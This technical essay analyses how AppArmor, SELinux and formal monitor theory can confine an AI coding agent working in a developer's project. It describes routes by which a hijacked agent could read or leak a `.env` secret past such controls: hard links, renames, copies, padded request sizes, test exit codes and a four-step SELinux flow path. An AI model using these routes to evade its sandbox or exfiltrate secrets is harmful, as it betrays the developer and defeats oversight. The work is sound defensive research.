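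Both languages also cover chmod and chown, which Landlock does not, so they come closer to enforcing R1. For R5, SELinux has a separate permission for deleting files (unlink), whereas AppArmor's w covers both writing and deleting. An SELinux policy could therefore let the agent edit the source code without deleting it, although the agent could still empty a file by writing to it. Neither language can make a commit depend on an earlier test run, as R3 requires.

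### Categories that separate containers

Types don't easily separate two containers that do the same kind of work. On systems with SELinux, container tools such as Podman normally run all containers in one domain, container_t, and give their files one type, container_file_t. They keep the containers apart with the level, the last part of the context. Each container gets two random categories out of 1,024, as in the level `s0:c12,c345`, and its private files get the same pair. The kernel allows access only if the type rules allow it and the process has every category on the file.

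Two agents working for different customers in separate containers therefore can't read each other's projects, even if one escapes its restricted view of the file system. This check doesn't block any agent from a file without categories, and administrators use this for shared folders. The scheme could also protect `.env` inside one container if the administrator gave the file a third category that the agent's process lacks.

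### Four ways to get at the secret

If the agent itself tries to link, rename or copy `.env`, both policies stop it. AppArmor lets the agent create a hard link called `notes.txt` only if the permissions on that name are a subset of those on the original file. The profile allows everything on `notes.txt` and nothing on `.env`, so the kernel refuses. SELinux refuses because the agent lacks the link permission on `agent_secret_t`. Renaming fails for similar reasons, and copying fails because the agent can't read the file. Neither policy lets the agent mount anything.

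The results differ when something outside the policy changes the files before the agent opens them. The change could come from the developer, a backup job or the harness's own file tools, which in Claude Code run outside the sandbox. The table shows the kernel's decision when the agent then tries to read the secret.

| What happened outside the policy | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made a hard link `notes.txt` to `.env` | allows | refuses |
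| Someone renamed `.env` to `settings.txt` | allows | refuses |
| Someone bind-mounted the project at `/workspace` | refuses, but also blocks the code | refuses |
| An editor replaced `.env` with a newly created file | refuses | usually allows |
| A script copied `.env` to `.env.bak` | allows | usually allows |

A hard link and its original are the same file with one label, and a renamed file keeps its label, so the SELinux rule still applies. AppArmor checks the new path, which is an ordinary path inside the project, and allows access under line 6. When a folder is renamed, AppArmor checks the folder but not the files in it, so if `.env` were in a subfolder, the agent could rename that folder and then read the secret at its new path. A deny pattern for any `.env` file anywhere in the project would prevent this.

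AppArmor's allow rules fail more safely than its deny rules when a bind mount makes a folder appear at a second location. At first the agent can't read anything under `/workspace`, the new location, because no rule allows it. The developer will probably notice and add a rule allowing that folder, but unless someone also copies the deny rule for `.env`, the agent can then read that file there. Under SELinux the files have the same labels at both locations, so the same rules apply.

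AppArmor handles newly created files better, because its deny rule covers any file at that path, including one created after the administrator loaded the profile. Under SELinux, a new file normally takes the type of its folder, here agent_project_t. Some editors save by writing a temporary file and moving it over the old one, which leaves `.env` readable by the agent until someone runs the labelling tool again. A transition rule can assign agent_secret_t to any file that the developer's processes create under the name `.env`, but the temporary file has a different name when it is created, and moving it doesn't change its label.

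The copy is the most serious case for R2. Under AppArmor, `.env.bak` is just another project file. Under SELinux, it takes the folder's type unless the copying tool preserves the context or a transition rule assigns the secret type. The administrator could put every program that needs the secret into a domain that can write only files of type `agent_secret_t`. The copies would then stay protected only if no other domain that can read the secret can write where the agent can read. The developer's unconfined processes break this condition. ActPlane avoids the problem by passing labels along while programs run, which, as Chen and colleagues note, neither SELinux nor AppArmor does.

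### The dispute over paths and labels

Supporters of path rules point out that an administrator can understand a profile by reading it next to a directory listing, and that files need no relabelling after a restore from backup. Path rules also work on file systems that can't store labels. Supporters of label rules reply that the same file can be reached in other ways, such as through a hard link or a bind mount. SELinux also gives every process and object a type, so an analyst can work out which domains can reach a given type across the whole system. Automated analysis of SELinux policies is based on this.

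The argument over paths and labels delayed AppArmor's entry into the kernel. SELinux joined the main Linux kernel in 2003. When AppArmor's developers began submitting their module in 2006, SELinux's supporters, among others, objected that a file can have several paths and that a path can refer to different files in different processes. The LSM hooks of that time also didn't pass on the mount through which a process had reached a file, which AppArmor needed to reconstruct the path. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, refused to exclude modules just because they were path-based. Linux gained hooks that supply paths in 2009, along with TOMOYO, another path-based module, and AppArmor followed in 2010.

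Some SELinux supporters also rejected the claim that paths were easier. They argued that the difficulty came from what Linux programs do, which users have to understand under either system. They had never expected ordinary users to write SELinux policy, which they saw as a low-level language for specialists. Their argument about difficulty seems right for the project folder. The AppArmor profile is shorter mainly because its path rules need no new types, but both versions require someone to know that Git uses hooks and that editors replace files.

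Distributions largely make the choice for their users. Around 2010, InternetNews' *AppArmor more user friendly than SELinux?* listed Red Hat with SELinux, and openSUSE and Ubuntu with AppArmor. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still use SELinux, and Ubuntu still uses AppArmor. Debian has enabled AppArmor by default since version 10 in 2019, and Arch Linux enables neither, according to Ludditus' blog post *Why are people consenting to using AppArmor or SELinux?* SUSE's distributions used AppArmor for well over a decade, but new installations of openSUSE Tumbleweed have used SELinux since February 2025, and SUSE Linux Enterprise 16 also moved to it. Landlock and eBPF programs can now run beside either module, but distributions still choose one of the two.

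### Comparing the protection of shipped policies

Chen and colleagues tried to replace the argument with a measurement. They set up servers with the policies that distributions shipped, reasoning that few people change them. Their tool, VulSAN, combined each policy with ordinary file permissions and a list of running services to compute minimal attack paths, the smallest sets of programs an attacker would have to compromise to reach a goal. In the main case, a remote attacker aimed to load a malicious kernel module.

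| System | Paths needing one compromised program | Paths needing two |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

With neither module, Ubuntu had seven attack paths through a single program, one for each network service that ran as root. SELinux removed only the path through the printing service, because Ubuntu's policy left most of the other services unconfined. AppArmor confined more of them. Fedora's SELinux policy did best under Chen and colleagues' assumption for this comparison that all programs are equally hard to compromise. The difference between the two SELinux systems is as striking as the difference between SELinux and AppArmor on Ubuntu, so the results reflect the policies more than the choice between file paths and labels.

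Labels alone also weren't enough for an accurate analysis. When Chen and colleagues left out ordinary file permissions, the tool reported five direct paths on Ubuntu that didn't exist. One went through the database server, which SELinux left unconfined but which couldn't load a kernel module because it didn't run as root.

In another scenario, the attacker leaves a malicious program on the disk and waits for a user to run it. On Ubuntu with SELinux, an attacker could do this by compromising any one of the network-facing services, and AppArmor offered no strong protection either. Neither system could distinguish the planted program from one that belonged there. A developer who uses an agent faces the same danger, because an agent confined to the project can still write a script that the developer later runs without confinement.

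These numbers describe software from 2007 and 2008. Chen and colleagues had already found that the then-current SELinux reference policy was tighter than Ubuntu's version. The Next Wave's *Raising the Bar in Operating System Security* (2009) quotes a report that SELinux had contained the damage from flaws in other software in a growing number of real cases. The journal belongs to the agency that created SELinux, so it isn't a neutral source. Such cases don't conflict with the comparison, though, because SELinux can contain the damage from a flaw in a service it confines without protecting an unconfined service on the same machine.

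### People writing their own policies

Schreuders and colleagues studied how well people can write such policies themselves. Their participants were mostly information technology students and members of Linux and security groups. Of the 46 who started, 39 finished. Each used SELinux, AppArmor and the researchers' own system, FBAC-LSM, in random order. In FBAC-LSM, the user specifies what kind of program to confine, such as a web browser or a game, and the system derives the detailed rules from that.

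With each system, participants had to confine the Opera browser and a Tetris game from an untrusted website. The game was a simulated Trojan horse that tried to read password files, change system settings and contact the network. Afterwards, Schreuders and colleagues replaced each program with one that tested which sensitive resources the policy still exposed.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
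|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 34.6 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Opera: enforced policy | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Opera: enforced policy, and the browser ran | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Game: enforced policy | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Game could read the file of password hashes | 9 of 9 | 28 of 38 | 9 of 39 |
| Average time, in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

The AppArmor and SELinux tools both relied on learning, in which the participant ran the program without enforcement and the tool proposed rules from the recorded actions. This worked tolerably for Opera, which was behaving normally, though many of the AppArmor profiles stopped it from running. For the Trojan horse, the recording included the attack, and the participant had to recognise and reject each malicious action. The participants who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux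 administrators. Some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains AppArmor's short times. Anthropic reported the same habit among users faced with an agent's permission prompts.

The study's text reports that 74% of participants with an enforced AppArmor profile (28 of 38) exposed the password hashes. But the 38 machines in the results table include 11 on which the game was unconfined, so at least 17 of the 27 enforced profiles (63%) exposed the hashes.

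The SELinux figures for the game are much weaker evidence. An existing rule in the distribution conflicted with the new policies, and by the time the researchers found it, only nine participants remained. Seven more SELinux machines froze at start-up, apparently because of rules that participants had written, and Schreuders and colleagues left those machines out of the counts. The researchers also had an interest in FBAC-LSM doing well, although they didn't tell participants who had made it. The study tested the graphical and command-line tools of 2009 along with the languages, so it can't show that labels are harder to use than paths.

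No one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer tools. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a usability study of seccomp, found little research on the usability of sandboxing interfaces and named the work of Schreuders and colleagues as the closest to its own. AppArmor has since added a prompt mode, in which the kernel passes the decision to a program outside the kernel when no rule covers a request. If that program passes the decision on to the user, the user needs the same judgement that most participants lacked when they reviewed the game's rules.

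## What theory says a system-call monitor can enforce

AppArmor and SELinux cannot make a commit depend on an earlier test run, but an eBPF program can approximate such a rule. Limits like this come from the design of the rule language, and a better language removes them. Other limits apply to every system-call monitor, whatever its language, and computer scientists have proved several of them.

### Runs, prefixes and safety properties

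A run is the possibly endless sequence of steps a program takes. A prefix of a run is everything up to some chosen step. For a monitor in the kernel, the steps are events such as opening a file or starting a program.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a single run of a program and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work like this. Such a monitor doesn't analyse the program's code, so its decisions can't depend on what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

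Schneider derived three conditions on any policy that such a monitor can enforce:

- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor sees no other runs.
- If a prefix breaks the policy, every continuation must break it too. The program might end at that prefix, so the monitor cannot let it pass in the hope of a later repair.
- Every run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a moment to act.

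Together these conditions define a safety property, a requirement for which every violation happens at a definite point in a single run. (Research on access matrices uses "safety" for a different question, whether a program could ever gain a particular right, which is undecidable in general.) A monitor that can only watch one run and stop it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

R1 is a safety property, because the first write outside the project folder breaks it and nothing later undoes that. "The project compiles when the session ends" is not a safety property, because the agent may break the build with its first edit and repair it with its tenth. To enforce it, a monitor that can only stop the agent would have to refuse the first edit. "The agent runs the tests at some point" is not a safety property either, because an agent that hasn't run them yet still might.

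Agent sandboxes usually return an error and let the program continue, whereas Schneider's monitor terminates it. Schneider argues that a monitor that can choose between the two responses enforces the same policies as one that can only terminate.

### An automaton for R3

Schneider writes enforceable policies as security automata. For each of its states, a security automaton lists the events it accepts and the state that follows each one. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and refuses any event not listed for the current state.

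R3, which lets the agent commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit, needs an automaton with three states. The automaton starts in Untested because the monitor has no record of whether the developer tested the project before the session.

| Event | In Untested | In Testing | In Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a program edits a project file | stay | go to Untested | go to Untested |
| a test run starts | go to Testing | does not occur | stay |
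| the test run succeeds | stay | go to Passed | stay |
| the test run fails | stay | go to Untested | stay |
| the agent commits | refuse | refuse | allow and stay |

All other events leave the state unchanged, and the table assumes that test runs don't overlap. The Testing state handles the case where an agent edits a file while the tests are running. The edit returns the automaton to Untested, and it stays there if the tests then succeed, because they may have used the old version of the file. A failure in Passed changes nothing because R3, as worded, requires only one success since the last edit. A developer who wants the latest result to count would change that entry to Untested.

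So R3 is a safety property, and an automaton this small needs almost no memory. Defining the events is harder. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its "Send" event covers every way of sending one, including obscure ones deep inside the system. Likewise, the "edit" event here must cover every way of changing a file. If a program maps a source file into its memory before the tests and changes it afterwards, the change involves no system call and the automaton stays in Passed. To be safe, the monitor would have to refuse commits while any process has a project file mapped for writing. The "commit" event must also cover a script that writes to Git's database without running Git.

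### What the power to change actions adds

Some monitors can do more than refuse an action. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models a monitor as a machine that receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that happen. An edit automaton can suppress an action, insert a new one, or do both.

A monitor is sound if everything it outputs meets the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already met the policy. A monitor that is sound but not transparent enforces the policy "conservatively". Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce any policy this way by producing the same acceptable output, or none, whatever the program does.

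Their example of what insertion adds is the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards first, a monitor that can only stop runs must either allow the boarding and risk the passenger never showing a ticket, or stop the run and risk blocking someone who was about to show one. A monitor that can insert actions shows the ticket to the driver itself, then lets the passenger board. This works only because it does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again.

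Ligatti and colleagues prove that if a monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it considers the next, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, even with the extra powers. Many system calls impose this constraint because the program needs a result before it can continue, as when it opens a file.

A monitor can escape this limit by holding actions back while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then releasing them once the whole sequence is valid. Databases handle transactions similarly. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) describes such a monitor, which can enforce every safety property and some policies that are not safety properties. A sandbox could use this technique to ensure that the project compiles at the end of the session. It would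 collect the agent's writes in a separate layer, which the agent sees as the real project, and copy them to disk only when the build works.

This method also works for deletions on the developer's own disk. The sandbox can hide a deleted file from the agent and keep the original until the developer has looked at the list of deletions. This gives a workable version of R5, but the developer has to read the list.

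A monitor can't let the agent continue as if a push had happened and decide later whether to allow it, because the hosting service sends back an encrypted answer that the monitor can't forge. It can delay the push while it asks the developer. Ligatti and colleagues give the similar example of a program that sends an email and acts on the reply. The monitor can't pretend to send the email and wait for the reply before deciding, because there is no reply until the email leaves the machine.

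### Limits on computation and timing

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, found that Schneider's original conditions admit some policies that no monitor can enforce. A monitor must also be able to compute, after each step, whether the run so far breaks the policy, and to respond without breaking the policy itself. A monitor that can only terminate the program can't enforce "the program writes a log entry before it ends", because terminating the program before it writes the entry would break the policy.

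The monitor must also respond in time to prevent the violation. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program announces that it has finished with the resource, and the service lends it to another program. If the first program then uses it again, the monitor detects the violation, but two programs already have the resource.

Open network connections raise the same problem for a rule such as "no network after reading `.env`". An agent could connect to a server first, then read the file and send the contents over the existing connection. A monitor that checks only `connect` would miss this. The monitor has to check every send, or close all connections before it allows the read.

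### Why R2 concerns sets of runs

Suppose a script uploads the text "blue42", and the password in `.env` is also "blue42". One run isn't enough to tell whether the script leaked the password. If the script uploads "blue42" whatever the file contains, perhaps because it is a colour code in the project, the upload reveals nothing about the password. If the script copies the text from the file, it has leaked the password. Both scripts upload the same bytes in this run, but they differ in what they would have uploaded if the password had been different.

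The standard form of this requirement is noninterference, in which secret inputs do not affect what an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982 for systems shared by users with different clearances. For R2, it means that any two runs that start alike except for the contents of `.env` must send the same messages to the outside world.

McLean proved in 1994 that information-flow requirements such as this are not properties of individual runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory on that observation. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and a program satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. "The system does not write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. Noninterference is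 a hyperproperty, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the program has.

Stopping some runs can never break a safety property, but it can violate a policy about the set of possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that picks its output at random from 0, 1 and the value of a secret bit. The output may hint at the secret, but the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. If only the runs that output the secret remain, the system reveals the bit every time, even though each of those runs was acceptable before.

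The same thing can happen with rules that label processes. Suppose the kernel labels any process that reads `.env`, passes the label through files, and refuses network access to labelled processes. A malicious script reads a password from `.env` and writes to a shared file only if the password's first bit is 1. A second process then reads the shared file and tries to send a message to the attacker's server. If the bit is 1, the second process acquires the label and the kernel refuses the connection; otherwise, the message gets through. The attacker learns the bit from whether the message arrives, although no labelled process sent anything over the network. Repeating this for every bit gives the whole password.

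In principle, a monitor could run the program twice, once with the real `.env` and once with a dummy, and compare the results. Hamlen and colleagues explain that this doesn't work in general, because two runs can have the same overall behaviour without matching step for step. The monitor might then have to wait indefinitely for one run to catch up before allowing the other's next step. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods, including monitoring, for checking requirements that relate several runs, but a kernel watching one agent session has only that session.

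Changing what the program receives is more promising. Hamlen and colleagues consider a folder containing a file whose existence is secret. A monitor cannot enforce this policy by watching for violations, because it would have to decide whether the program behaves as it would without the file. But a tool that modifies the program can make every folder listing omit the file. A program that doesn't depend on the file then behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. Bubblewrap does something similar when it leaves `.env` out of a command's view of the disk. This fully protects a password in that file from the confined command, provided the command has no other way to reach it, but it also prevents the command from using the password.

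### A harmless run that the stricter rule stops

A monitor that watches one run can still protect `.env` by enforcing a safety property stricter than R2. Schneider's example, which forbids sending after any file read, needs only two states, and so does a version for `.env`. The monitor starts in Unread and moves to Read when any process in the session opens the file. In Read, it blocks all network sends by any process in the session.

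This rule prevents the secret from leaking through the shared file. If two runs have the same inputs except for the contents of `.env`, and no copies of the secret exist elsewhere, the runs are the same until some process opens `.env`, and neither sends anything afterwards. The rule can't distinguish a send that depends on the secret from one that doesn't.

Take a session in which the project's tests load a database password from `.env`:

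1. The agent edits `src/login.py` and deletes the obsolete file, as the developer asked.
2. The agent runs the tests. The test program opens `.env`, logs in to a database on the same machine, and all tests pass. The automaton moves to Read.
3. The agent commits. R3 allows this, because the tests have passed since the last edit.
4. The agent pushes the commit to a feature branch. The kernel refuses.

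The commit contains the edit and the deletion but nothing from `.env`, and the session meets all five requirements, yet it is refused. R3 requires the agent to test before it commits, and the agent must commit before it can push. If the tests read `.env`, the two rules together refuse every session in which the agent fixes the bug, commits and pushes. Schneider notes that monitors running side by side enforce the combination of their policies. Here, the combination blocks the whole task, although each rule alone leaves a way to do useful work.

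The harness adds another problem because it sends test output to the model on the vendor's servers. A rule that covers the harness stops the agent after its first test run, but exempting it lets the harness send the password off the machine whenever a test prints it.

### Two sessions that a monitor cannot tell apart

R4 and R5 fail for a different reason. Whether a push changes the main branch and whether the user asked for a deletion are both facts about a single run, and each violation happens at a definite moment. But the monitor doesn't observe the fact that determines whether a violation occurred. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish such failures from those caused by a lack of computing power. A more powerful monitor might fix the latter, but if the observable events are inadequate, no mechanism that relies on them can enforce the policy.

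Suppose a monitor's response to each event (allow, refuse, delay or anything else) depends only on what it has observed so far. Suppose also that session *a* meets the requirement, session *b* would break it, and the two produce the same observations as long as the monitor responds to them in the same way.

The monitor has observed nothing before the first event, and that event looks the same in both sessions, so the monitor gives the same response. Now suppose it has given the same responses to the first *n* events. By assumption, event *n* + 1 also looks the same in both sessions, so the monitor has the same information and responds in the same way. By induction, its responses agree throughout. The monitor therefore either lets both sessions finish, in which case *b* breaks the requirement, or interferes with both, in which case *a* loses legitimate work.

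The argument holds whatever the monitor's rule language, memory or speed, so replacing the rule with a language model that judges the same events would not help. Letting the monitor edit actions would not help either, because identical inputs lead to identical edits. A monitor that decides at random does no better. If it stops each session with probability *p*, it wrongly stops *a* with probability *p* and wrongly allows *b* with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1.

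If the two distributions of observations differ slightly, the monitor can do slightly better than guessing. Its two error rates then add up to at least 1 − *d*, where *d* measures the difference between the distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap.

**R4.** Suppose a script asks the hosting service, over an encrypted connection, for the text of a task. The text names a branch, and the script sends an encrypted request to add a commit to that branch. In session *a* the branch is "auth", a feature branch, and in session *b* it is "main". In both sessions the kernel observes the same program opening the same files, connecting to the same address and sending the same number of bytes, since both names have four letters. The branch name never appears in a path, a program's argument or an unencrypted message. A monitor limited to these events therefore cannot allow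 the commit to "auth" and refuse the commit to "main".

**R5.** The worked example already contains such a pair: two identical deletions, only one of which the user requested. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* gives a similar database example, where deleting records looks dangerous until it turns out that the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data". Under its proposed specification, the system can suspend an unclear action until it has more information. This is a sensible response to R5 because it adds an observation instead of guessing.

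### What would break the argument

The argument about R4 assumes that ciphertext reveals only its size, timing and destination address, but size and timing can carry some information about the contents. A push to a feature branch with a long name is a few bytes longer than a push to main, so a monitor might guess the branch correctly more often than not when the agent is careless rather than malicious. A malicious script can pad its messages to hide the difference, which makes size a weaker signal against deliberate attacks, where detection matters most.

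A monitor can also get the branch name elsewhere, for example from Git's arguments. Some tools read a program's data before the program encrypts it. The argument doesn't apply to a monitor that uses them, because that monitor has a different set of observations. After a successful push, Git normally updates a local file named after the remote branch, so a monitor that watches file names could detect a push to main, but only after main has changed.

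*AgenticOS* proposes to remove the assumption. In its design, the agent has no direct access to network connections and sends structured messages to a gateway, which holds the credentials and does the encryption. The branch could then be an explicit field in the message, and the gateway could check it and refuse changes to main before encrypting anything. Programs that expect an ordinary network connection, including Git, would need replacements or adapters. Alternatively, the hosting service can refuse changes to main, since it already decrypts every request.

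For R5, the monitor needs to get the developer's request from outside. In *AgenticOS*, the agent submits a declaration of its task before it starts, and the system grants capabilities based on that declaration. The paper assumes that the declaration comes from a trusted source, since a hijacked or mistaken agent could otherwise declare the wrong task.

Schneider's positive result also depends on assumptions about the monitor. It must meet Anderson's conditions of complete mediation and tamper resistance, and it must be able to stop the program from producing further events. He gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

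### Covert channels and the confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the confinement problem in 1973. A customer gives private data to a service program and wants to be sure the program can't pass it to anyone else. Lampson pointed out that the program can leak the data through covert channels, which nobody designed for communication. For example, it can change the load on the machine, which another program can measure. Like Lampson's service program, an agent that has to use `.env` for the tests has access to private data that it could leak.

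An agent with permission to use the network can quickly leak a password or access key through a covert channel. An access key of 40 characters from a 64-character alphabet contains 240 bits. If a script pads each request to one of 16 sizes, each request carries 4 bits, and 60 ordinary-looking requests carry the whole key. Someone watching the encrypted traffic could read the key from the request sizes without decrypting anything. The two-state rule blocks this by refusing all sends after the read. But if a connection is still open, the program can leak information by choosing when to close it, because closing a connection normally sends a packet.

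*AgenticOS* lists call frequency, output size and timing among the channels it has to address. Its gateway pads messages to standard sizes and controls their pace, and its kernel controls how processor time is shared. These measures reduce the rate at which information can leak, but they also delay and enlarge legitimate messages, so a designer has to choose how much leakage to accept.

### When a stricter rule is enough

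Developers might accept a rule stricter than the policy they intend if it prevents every violation and only occasionally refuses acceptable behavior. In Schneider's theory, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original, because removing runs never breaks a safety property. But he adds that the stricter policy may also forbid acceptable runs, and that in the extreme case it forbids all of them.

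The reply works well when the rule blocks only actions the task doesn't need. If the project's tests don't use `.env`, the developer can forbid opening it and lose nothing. It also works when a blocked action has an easy alternative. The developer could give the tests a throwaway password for a test database, so the real secret can stay out of the agent's reach, or push the finished branch personally at the end of the session. If one leak would do far more harm than many blocked sessions, a strict rule may be right even when it is inconvenient.

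For each requirement, the table gives a stricter rule and the legitimate work that rule would block. Each rule assumes that the monitor sees every event the rule refers to.

| Requirement | Stricter rule | Legitimate work it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | no writes outside the project folder, including temporary directories | tools that keep caches or temporary files elsewhere |
| R2 | no network sends by any process after one opens `.env` | every push after tests that use the secret |
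| R3 | no commits while any process has a project file open or mapped for writing; otherwise as in the automaton | commits while a log or development database in the folder is in use |
| R4 | no network access | every push, and every download of a software package |
| R5 | no removing, emptying or overwriting of files that existed before the session | the requested deletion, and the bug fix itself |

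The rules for R1 and R3 block little useful work, and a developer can often rearrange the tools to avoid the refusals. The R2 rule blocks no useful work if the tests need no secrets, but it blocks the whole task in a project like the one in the worked example.

The rule for R4 doesn't satisfy R4, which allows the agent to push a feature branch but forbids it to change main. A permission requires certain runs to be possible, so it is a condition on the whole set of runs, and refusing more runs can break it. Over-restriction can guarantee the prohibition in R4 only by giving up the permission. For R5, holding changes for the developer to review is more practical than a rule so strict that it stops the bug fix.

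## Formal analysis of SELinux and access-matrix policies

A monitor checks one session as it happens. An administrator can also analyze the policy beforehand to find out what any session under it could do, such as whether a password could reach the network through a chain of permitted steps. Computer scientists proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer a related question for every possible system. SELinux mostly avoids that problem because its rules don't change while programs run.

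### Whether a right can leak

Anderson's matrix records the rights that subjects have over objects at a single moment. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added commands that change the matrix. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one example, the owner of a file gives another process the right to read it.

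A system leaks a right if some sequence of commands enters that right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Leaks are often harmless, because people also share files this way. The analyst therefore removes the trusted subjects from the matrix before checking what the remaining subjects could do.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every access-matrix system, whether its commands can ever add a given right to a matrix cell that lacked it. Their proof makes the commands imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of moves. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

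In the proof, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that its subject has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, on the subject for the cell the machine is reading. Suppose the table tells the machine, when it reads X in state q, to write Y, move one cell left and enter state p. The matching command is:

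```
command move(left, here)
  if left owns here, and here has q and X over itself
  then delete q and X from (here, here)
       enter Y into (here, here)
       enter p into (left, left)
```

Another kind of command creates a new subject when the Turing machine moves past the last tape cell it has used. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix simulates the machine one move at a time. The right for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that decided whether a right can leak would also solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

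The question becomes decidable if each command can perform only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues call such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. It is also decidable if commands cannot create subjects or objects, although computing the answer can then probably still take exponential time. Forbidding deletion doesn't make it decidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Harrison and colleagues stress that an analyst may still be able to prove a particular system safe.

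Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main undecidability theorem. One was the assumption that deletions don't matter when each command performs one operation. If every cell already contains a right, for example, that right can leak only after some command has deleted it from a cell. Tripunitara and Li suspect that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman meant to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, and they show that this question is undecidable too.

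### From rights to flows in SELinux

The 1976 Turing-machine proof needs commands that create subjects and give them new rights. In SELinux, the allow rules form a matrix over types. Each file a program creates gets a type that the policy already declares, and an ordinary program can't add an allow rule, so the matrix stays the same until someone with the necessary permission loads a new policy or changes one of its switches. An analyst should treat any domain that can do this as able to do anything. Ordinary Linux permissions are closer to the 1976 commands, because a file's owner can change them at any time.

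With a fixed matrix, anyone can look up whether `agent_t` may read `agent_secret_t`. Whether the secret's contents could reach `agent_t` through other programs takes more work. Sarna-Starosta and Stoller (2004), in *Policy Analysis for Security-Enhanced Linux*, describe the usual method, which they took from an earlier tool called SLAT. It sorts permissions into read-like and write-like ones and turns the policy into a graph:

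- If a domain has a write-like permission on a type, the graph has an edge from the domain to the type.
- If a domain has a read-like permission on a type, the graph has an edge from the type to the domain.

Information can flow from A to B if a path leads from A to B. Checking for such a path replaces the undecidable question about rights with a standard graph search that visits each edge at most once.

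Analysts can define the graph's nodes in different ways. SLAT uses whole security contexts, including the user and role. A graph of types alone is smaller and faster to search, but it can contain paths that the full rules forbid.

### A secret that reaches the network in four steps

Suppose the administrator improves the agent's SELinux policy by running the project's tests in their own domain, `test_t`. The tests may read the password in `.env` but can't use the network, while the agent can use the network but can't read `.env`. With the rules for folders, ports and starting programs left out, the policy is:

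```
1  allow test_t  agent_secret_t:file read;
2  allow test_t  agent_project_t:file read;
3  allow test_t  agent_project_t:file write;
4  allow agent_t agent_project_t:file read;
5  allow agent_t agent_project_t:file write;
6  allow agent_t self:tcp_socket { connect read write };
```

In rule 6, `self` refers to the agent's own connections. The analyst adds a network node to represent everything outside the machine.

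| Rule | Edge in the graph | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `agent_secret_t` → `test_t` | tests log in to a database |
| 2 | `agent_project_t` → `test_t` | tests run the project's code |
| 3 | `test_t` → `agent_project_t` | tests save caches and reports |
| 4 | `agent_project_t` → `agent_t` | the agent reads the code |
| 5 | `agent_t` → `agent_project_t` | the agent edits the code |
| 6 | `agent_t` → network, and back | the agent pushes and downloads |

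The search starts at `agent_secret_t` and reaches `test_t` by rule 1, `agent_project_t` by rule 3, `agent_t` by rule 4 and the network by rule 6. A secret could leak along this path by accident if a failing test writes its database login to a log in the project folder and the agent commits and pushes the log. A hijacked agent could also leak it on purpose by writing a test that copies the password.

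SELinux's built-in neverallow statements specify permissions that the policy must not grant. A neverallow statement that bars `agent_t` from reading `agent_secret_t` would pass here, because it checks only direct access.

The path breaks if rule 3 is changed so that the tests write to a new type, `test_output_t`, which the agent can't read. A search from the secret then reaches only `test_t` and `test_output_t`. Moving the push into a separate Git domain wouldn't break the path, since Git has to read the project to upload it.

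With the repair, the agent can no longer read why a test failed. The repair's protection also depends on what was left out, such as the tests' exit status. When the agent starts the tests directly, it receives this status, a number from 0 to 255, so a malicious test could send out 8 bits of the password per run, or a 240-bit access key in 30 runs.

### Programs that may break the rule

The developer's own domain, `unconfined_t`, can also use the network, so the full graph contains a path through it regardless of rule 3. Most real systems have such domains, and a goal of "no path" would fail on nearly all of them. Analysts therefore usually ask whether every path from A to B passes through a trusted type T. They can check this by removing T from the graph and searching for a path again.

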